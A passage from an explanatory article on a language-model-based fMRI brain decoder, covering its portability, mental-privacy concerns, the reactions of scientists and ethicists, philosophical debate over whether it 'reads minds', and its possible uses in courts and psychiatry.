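Their main hope is functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures blood flow by shining light through the skull from a wearable cap. Huth said in UT Austin's release that fNIRS measures "exactly the same kind of signal" as fMRI, so the approach should carry over, although with lower resolution. The team tested this by blurring its fMRI data to the resolution of a research-grade fNIRS headset. The decoded result "doesn't get that much worse," Huth told Scientific American. But blurring imitates only the loss of detail, and a real cap's readings are also affected by hair, movement and the short distance that light travels into the brain. Headsets that were good enough were too expensive for consumers, and the resolution of the cheaper ones was far too low. Huth was working with scientists at Washington University on a better device.

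Later work with a dense form of the same optical technique gives him some support. *Visual Semantic Encoding and Identification of Naturalistic Movies* used it to map how the brain represents more than 1,700 features of films and to identify which clip a person was watching. Researchers had done this with fMRI before, but not with optical imaging. The result shows that optical imaging can detect information about meaning, but not whether it can detect enough for the decoder, because picking out a known clip is much easier than writing continuous text.

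Huth's team also mentioned EEG, which is already cheap and common, but its prospects look worse. d'Ascoli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used data from 723 people and found that words were harder to decode from EEG than from MEG, which is much less portable. Words people heard were also harder to decode than words they read. Decoding improved steadily with more data, so the difficulty may not last.

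### From "my brain" to "yet"

Huth's comments on privacy have changed less than the technology. The first good results came in May 2020, when Tang, working from home during the pandemic, saw a jumbled sentence about a driver's license on the screen. Huth was delighted. But he was also one of the people whose scans the team was decoding, and he later recalled thinking, "Oh my god. We can look inside my brain." He told Scientific American that he imagined thought police and forced interrogations, and worried that people would think the team had created something terrible.

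The experiments on cooperation, which began in late 2021, partly calmed these fears. By the time the study appeared in 2023, both scientists described the danger as real but not immediate. Tang told Scientific American that the decoder "can't work yet to do really nefarious things", and wanted policies in place before it could. Huth told Brisbin that the concerns were "not very acute" but on the horizon. He also hoped that consumers might one day use such a system at home to search for things or control a computer. The two had also filed a patent application, so they had an interest in the technology's success as well as its regulation.

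According to Scientific American, they wanted to rule out decoding people without their knowledge or while they are resting rather than performing a task. They would keep decoders out of the legal system and bar employers from using workers' brain data without consent. They also thought people should use a decoder only where the user can check the result. A paralyzed patient, for example, could answer yes or no when asked whether a decoded sentence is right. Such checks are needed because the decoder tends to produce false details. Requiring them would also exclude most of the frightening uses, since an unwilling person has no reason to correct the text.

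In November 2025 a reporter for *Nature* asked Huth, by then at the University of California, Berkeley, about "mind captioning", a newer system that writes descriptions of videos from fMRI scans. Tomoyasu Horikawa of NTT Communication Science Laboratories in Japan developed it. According to Scientific American's reprint of the article, he used a language model to turn the captions of more than 2,000 videos into numerical signatures of their meaning. A second program learned to predict these signatures from the scans of six participants. A text generator then repeatedly revised a sentence to bring it closer to the predicted signature. For a clip of someone leaping from a waterfall, it began with "spring flow" and by the hundredth guess had reached "a person jumps over a deep water fall on a mountain ridge". Huth called the amount of detail surprising.

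Horikawa's system also described videos that participants were only remembering. In June 2023, The Dallas Morning News' *A 'brain decoder' can read minds. But how good is it?* had reassured readers that the Texas decoder "can't scan memories". Horikawa's result weakens that reassurance, at least for a clip a person has recently seen and is trying to recall.

Huth told the reporter that such findings raise concerns about mental privacy. He and Horikawa both said that neither of their systems crosses a line, because both require the participant's consent and neither can discern private thoughts. "Nobody has shown you can do that, yet," Huth said. The claim about consent is open to the same objection as before, because the machines require cooperation, and people can sometimes be forced to cooperate. The claim about private thoughts fits the experiments, in which Horikawa's participants recalled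 clips the researchers had shown them and Huth's imagined stories on request. Neither team tried to decode a thought that somebody wanted to keep secret.

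## What did outside scientists and ethicists make of the claim?

Hardly any outside experts thought someone could use the 2023 decoder to read a person's mind in secret. The experts disagreed about how early to make rules and which devices to cover. Philosophers mostly argued about whether the decoder reads minds even when the person cooperates, and their answers differed largely because they set different standards for mind reading.

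### Is there a threat to mental privacy?

Rainer Goebel, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, gave the firmest reassurance. His laboratory uses fMRI for brain-computer interfaces, which let people communicate or control a device through brain activity. In comments that the Science Media Centre sent to journalists, he called it "virtually impossible" to gain secret access to someone's mind with the decoder, because the person would have to cooperate during many hours of training and again during the decoding. Training no longer has to take many hours, but the person still has to cooperate at both stages.

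Goebel also thought the study oversold its uses. He said there was a lot of "hand waving" and that a layperson would expect powerful decoders in everyday life soon. He found the results for imagined stories and silent films unconvincing because they rested on little data and contained many more errors. For a patient who cannot move or speak, he said, the system must above all avoid producing false statements. He predicted that fMRI interfaces would stay in research with small numbers of people. So far he has been right, as the Texas group's later studies tested only a handful of people each.

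Two other neuroscientists also saw no immediate cause for worry. Tara Spires-Jones of the University of Edinburgh said there was "likely a very long way to go" before anyone had to worry about scanners detecting thoughts. Edmund Lalor of the University of Rochester told The Columbian that scientists were "very, very far away" from quickly reading anybody's mind without their knowledge. The newspaper added that the decoder could take hours to process its predictions.

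David Rodríguez-Arias Vailhen, a bioethicist at the University of Granada, saw the same results as a warning. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction to an interface capable of reconstructing long sentences from brain images* (2023), he describes the decoder modestly, writing that after hours of training it can tell whether someone is thinking through Little Red Riding Hood or the Three Little Pigs. But he adds that a trained machine might one day translate bits of a person's thoughts without consent, for example during sleep.

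A sleeping person cannot block the decoder by listing animals, but nobody has reported trying the Texas decoder on a sleeper, and it seems to need a person's attention. The closest evidence is older work by a Japanese team led by Yukiyasu Kamitani, which used fMRI to decode the broad subject matter of dreams, according to Scientific American. That team also interviewed the sleepers, so it had their cooperation. Romain Brette, the theoretical neuroscientist who doubted that the Texas decoder was close to reading thoughts, told MIT Technology Review that it might help to infer "on a general level" what someone had dreamed.

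Other people who wanted early action were careful not to exaggerate what the decoder could do. Gabriel Lázaro-Muñoz, a bioethicist at Harvard Medical School, told *Nature*, in remarks that Quartz reprinted, that he was "not calling for panic" but that the work was "a big wake-up call". Laura Gwilliams, a Stanford neuroscientist quoted in Mesa's *What Can ChatGPT-like Language Models Tell Us About the Brain?*, wanted the discussion to start now "so that we're not caught unaware". Gopala Anumanchipalli, a neural engineer at Berkeley, told Science News that he was "delighted" by the study. He also said it is hard to pause research after the fact. Even Goebel thought society should set general rules for brain-computer interfaces and privacy.

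The sharper disagreement is about where the danger will come from. Goebel expected it to come from implants like Neuralink's, and "certainly not" from fMRI scanners, which nobody can carry around. But Rafael Yuste, a Columbia University neuroscientist who campaigns for legal rights over brain data, told Scientific American that the battle will be over "the non-invasive, the commercial". Devices that need no surgery largely fall outside medical regulation, and companies can sell them to anyone.

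Goebel and Yuste are probably judging danger differently. Goebel focuses on the quality of the signal, which is far better inside the skull, while Yuste focuses on how many people might wear a device and who would own the recordings. Yuste's foundation surveyed the user agreements of 30 neurotechnology companies and found that all of them claimed ownership of users' brain data. That is a problem even if today's headsets reveal little, because companies can keep the recordings.

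Yuste is less convincing on what the headsets can already do. Yuste's column *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns* (2025) begins with a Stanford study that decoded inner speech from four paralyzed patients. Those patients had electrodes in their brains, which fits Goebel's view. Yuste also writes that several studies, including one by Meta, have shown "effective" decoding of language with EEG caps. But d'Ascoli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, got weaker results from EEG than from MEG.

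Nita Farahany, a Duke University scholar of law and ethics, told Cottier in *Can AI Read Your Mind?* that coercion may not be the greatest threat. People might voluntarily sign away access to their thoughts, as they already do with their online data, and advertisers or employers could then exploit that access. The cooperation tests do not address this problem, and the need for a willing person, which Goebel considers a safeguard, would not protect people who had agreed to be decoded. But Farahany's scenario requires a working wearable decoder, which does not yet exist.

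Farahany wants an international right to "cognitive liberty", under which people would own their brain data by default. Yuste wants a new treaty and perhaps an agency to supervise neurotechnology. Jared Genser, the human rights lawyer who founded the Neurorights Foundation with him, thinks reinterpreting existing privacy treaties would be enough and would work faster. Scientific American covers their campaign alongside the decoder, but the campaign's best-known success, Chile's 2021 constitutional amendment to protect mental privacy, came two years before the Texas study appeared in a journal.

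### Four conditions for mind reading

The privacy debate leaves open whether "mind reading" is the right name for what happens with a willing person. Three philosophers had proposed a test for this more than a year before the journal published the study. Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs (2022), in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*, suggest that the idea fascinates people because it promises access to a thought without speech, writing or signs. On their definition, a brain-imaging method reads a mind if it meets four conditions:

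1. It discerns mental content, meaning something that the person is thinking or perceiving.
2. It does so by predicting some property of the experiment, such as which picture is on the screen.
3. During the test, it does not depend on the person deliberately producing words or other agreed symbols.
4. The program that computes the prediction takes only neural data as input.

This is a low bar. Rathkopf and colleagues accept that a program reads minds if it can tell from a scan whether someone is looking at a face or a house, and they conclude that mind reading had already been going on for 20 years. They rejected stricter conditions, including a proposal by the neuroscientists Frank Tong and Michael Pratte that the decoded information must be "fundamentally private and subjective". Such a result could be checked only by asking the person, and an answer in words would break the third condition.

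The decoder meets the first two conditions, at least roughly, when a person listens to a story. It predicts the words in the recording, and those words show something of what the listener is taking in. It also meets the third, because the listener isn't deliberately producing words. The same is true of the silent films, unless the viewers were narrating them on purpose.

Imagined stories are harder to classify. Rathkopf and colleagues exclude from their definition of mind reading devices that pick up silent speech from muscle signals in the face and neck, and even a device that reads the brain's commands to those muscles, if the person controls them intentionally. Participants who silently told a story on request were also producing words on purpose, although the Texas decoder tracks meaning rather than muscle commands. The definition may therefore exclude the experiment closest to private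 thought even though it covers the one in which people listened to podcasts, which is probably the reverse of what most newspaper readers would expect.

The fourth condition is the hardest to apply to the decoder, because GPT-1 supplies the candidate words. Rainey, the philosopher quoted earlier, writes that using a text-based algorithm is "already enough to rule out" mind reading on this definition. But Rathkopf and colleagues meant the condition to exclude clues from behavior, such as how long a person takes to press a button. They treat background knowledge separately, as something a decoder can rely on to varying degrees.

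Their example is a decoder that Huth and colleagues described in 2016. It matched brain activity during film clips to 1,705 labels, and used a database of word meanings to avoid rating "station wagon" as more probable than "car". They think the database makes the decoder less proficient at mind reading but does not disqualify it. They contrast it with an imaginary version in which the researchers also enter the color of every car in the films, so the program could get a car's color right with little information from the brain.

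GPT-1 falls somewhere between these two. It contributes much more than a database of word meanings, including grammar and how personal stories usually unfold, but its training data did not include the stories used in the test. The decoder therefore probably meets the fourth condition as Rathkopf and colleagues intended it, though it relies heavily on background knowledge. The same question arises for the video-captioning system in *Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025), where a language model also shapes the sentences.

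Rathkopf and colleagues also rate mind reading on three other scales:

- **Granularity** is how finely a method can tell thoughts apart. Here the decoder does well. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Cottier that earlier decoders had faced a multiple-choice question and that this one had to "fill in the blank".
- **Generalizability** is how far the test can differ from the training. The 2023 decoder handled new stories and even films, but not new people.
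- **Independence from the stimulus** is how far the decoded thought comes from the person and not from the experiment. The decoder does worst here, because the researchers set every task. Rathkopf and colleagues imagine a program that picks an obscure painter's name out of somebody's wandering thoughts. The Texas decoder cannot recover names even from a story playing in the person's ears.

Two other philosophers, Baron and Judge (2024), set a much stricter standard for mind reading. In *Can AI read our minds?*, they argue that it needs exact matches between mental states and brain states. A mind reader would have to distinguish seeing a red rose from smelling one, imagining one, or thinking that red roses are your mother's favorite. In their article for The Conversation, they call the decoder's better-than-chance results "seriously impressive", but add that even a perfect version would follow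 only continuous stories, which make up little of mental life. This is a strong argument against the idea that the decoder could transcribe a whole mind, but a weaker one against the claim that it reads part of one, since a person can read one page of a diary without reading the rest.

### Does the decoder recover meaning or attach labels?

The Texas team wrote that its decoder recovers the meaning of what people hear and imagine. Rainey's main objection is that it only labels brain states with likely words, and this objection would stand even if GPT-1 met all four conditions. He credits the team with not claiming to read minds, but thinks that its talk of meaning encourages that claim.

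According to this argument, a listener who hears "it's cold" may close the window because they have understood a reason to do so. A language model has only the statistics of which words tend to follow which. Matching its words to a brain state is therefore like teaching someone the Dutch word *konijn* by pointing at a rabbit, which picks out the animal but does not show how the person thinks about it.

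Suppose a person in a scanner looks at Clark Kent, who is secretly Superman, and the decoder returns "I see Superman". Whether that is right depends on what the person knows. Someone who has never learned the secret sees only a reporter. Someone who knows it might look at the gap in the crowd where Clark was standing and think of Superman. Rainey argues that the language model cannot use the brain data to tell these cases apart, because it has no grasp of what it means to know someone under one description and not another.

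Rainey also gives an example of real output. A participant heard a narrator who was crying and had no shoes or wallet, but was fine because they had cigarettes. The decoder described someone crying in a car with no purse and no money for gas, and left out the reason the narrator was fine. Rainey suggests that crying and lacking things may simply appear together in the text that trained the model.

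The Texas team's experiments test the suggestion about crying, because they kept GPT-1 the same and changed only the match between decoder and brain. If GPT-1's learned patterns explained the results, a decoder trained on one person should have worked nearly as well on another, and it should have kept working when a participant ignored the story. Neither happened, so the extra information in the successful runs must have come from the scan.

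Rainey also calls the brain data "essentially a prompt" for the language model, which gets the mechanism wrong. A prompt is text that a model continues, whereas the decoder uses the scan to choose which of GPT-1's continuations to keep.

But these controls show only that the scan carried information about the story as a whole, not that it supplied any particular detail. GPT-1 could easily have invented the missing gas money. The controls also do not address the Clark Kent problem, since a decoder could closely follow the subject of a thought and still miss how the person understands it. The decoder's trouble with who did what to whom is a plainer failure of the same general kind. Rainey seems right that the output is not the participant's full meaning, but "labeling" understates what the method can do, since it can follow an unfamiliar story.

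Rainey anticipates the objection that reliably guessing what someone is thinking is close enough to mind reading. He accepts that this has intuitive appeal, but answers that people change their minds for reasons, while brain states follow physical causes, and a statistical model captures only the changes in brain states. This is a real difference between predicting a thought and understanding it, but it would not comfort someone whose secret was revealed by an accurate prediction.

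Brette instead questioned how much information the scan provides. A much more accurate decoder could persuade him, but Rainey would raise the same objection even if the decoder got every word right.

Several scientists were more impressed. Sarah Wandelt, a computational neuroscientist at Caltech, called the study "very impressive" in Science News and said it gave a glimpse of what might be possible. Marcel Just, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, told NPR that the team was trying to decode "more freeform thought" than earlier systems, which had relied on brain areas that help articulate words. The Conversation's *The brain is the most complicated object in the universe*, by academics outside the laboratory, called the work the closest science had come to reading someone's mind. It also said that the decoded thoughts belonged to people unable to communicate, but all three participants could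 speak.

### Are thoughts entirely in the head?

Rainey returned to the subject in 2025 with a more general argument in *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content*. The paper lists the Texas decoder among four apparent cases of mind reading, and Rainey asks whether the brain alone can determine what a person is thinking. Externalism is the view that it cannot, because what a thought is about depends partly on the world outside the head.

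One of the examples comes from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Donald has gout and believes that he does not have arthritis. He is wrong, because gout is a form of arthritis. In a community where people used "arthritis" for every inflammation of the joints except gout, the same belief would be true, even though nothing in Donald's brain would be different. A scan would look identical in both cases, so the scan alone cannot show what Donald's belief is about.

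Rainey wants to raise enough doubt that people talk about predicting mental states rather than reading minds, without trying to prove externalism. But the same argument may imply that we can't understand speech. If Donald said aloud that he did not have arthritis, the sound of his words would not settle their meaning either, yet his doctor would understand him because they share a language and a world. Researchers also share these with their participants and can always rely on them when interpreting a scan.

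Like Rainey, Rathkopf and colleagues cite the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Quine argued that different translations of the same words can be equally defensible. They accept that this makes any wording for a decoded thought somewhat uncertain, but they do not treat that as a barrier to mind reading, because translation between ordinary languages is uncertain in the same way.

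Yuste's campaign treats mental privacy as a new human right, while Rainey thinks new rights are unnecessary because the technology does not expose the mind. He worries instead that institutions may reduce people to their data and ignore what they say about themselves. To prevent this, he would protect brain recordings and closely check how anyone uses predictions from them. Both proposals would still restrict what a company can do with a recording.

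### Belief in court and in psychiatry

Rainey's warning about misuse does not depend on any of this philosophy. A court or a psychiatrist looking for "hidden thoughts" might take the decoder for a real mind reader and trust text that is partly invented. Huth and Tang also wanted to keep decoders out of the legal system. *Mental state decoders*, a 2024 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, goes further. It argues that fMRI-based decoders in general probably cannot be used for real-world decisions, for logical and ethical reasons, and that scientists should spend their time and money elsewhere.

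Opinions on psychiatry are more divided. In the NPR report that Michigan Public carried, Just said this general approach would "solve that puzzle someday", meaning the puzzle of mental illness. He was talking about research into causes, which can tolerate errors that would be dangerous in a diagnosis. In 2024 Rainey wrote that the technology was by no means a reliable diagnostic tool. He thought a therapist and a patient might use its output to start a conversation, but that the risk of inappropriate text would probably outweigh the benefit. The following year he was somewhat more hopeful about tools for exploring mental illness, provided everyone treated the results as predictions.

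Rainey asked scientists to stress that such systems are fallible and only make predictions, and asked the popular media to reassess their claims about mind reading. The "mind reading" label can change whom people believe. For example, a court that thinks a decoder reads minds may trust its text over a suspect's denial.
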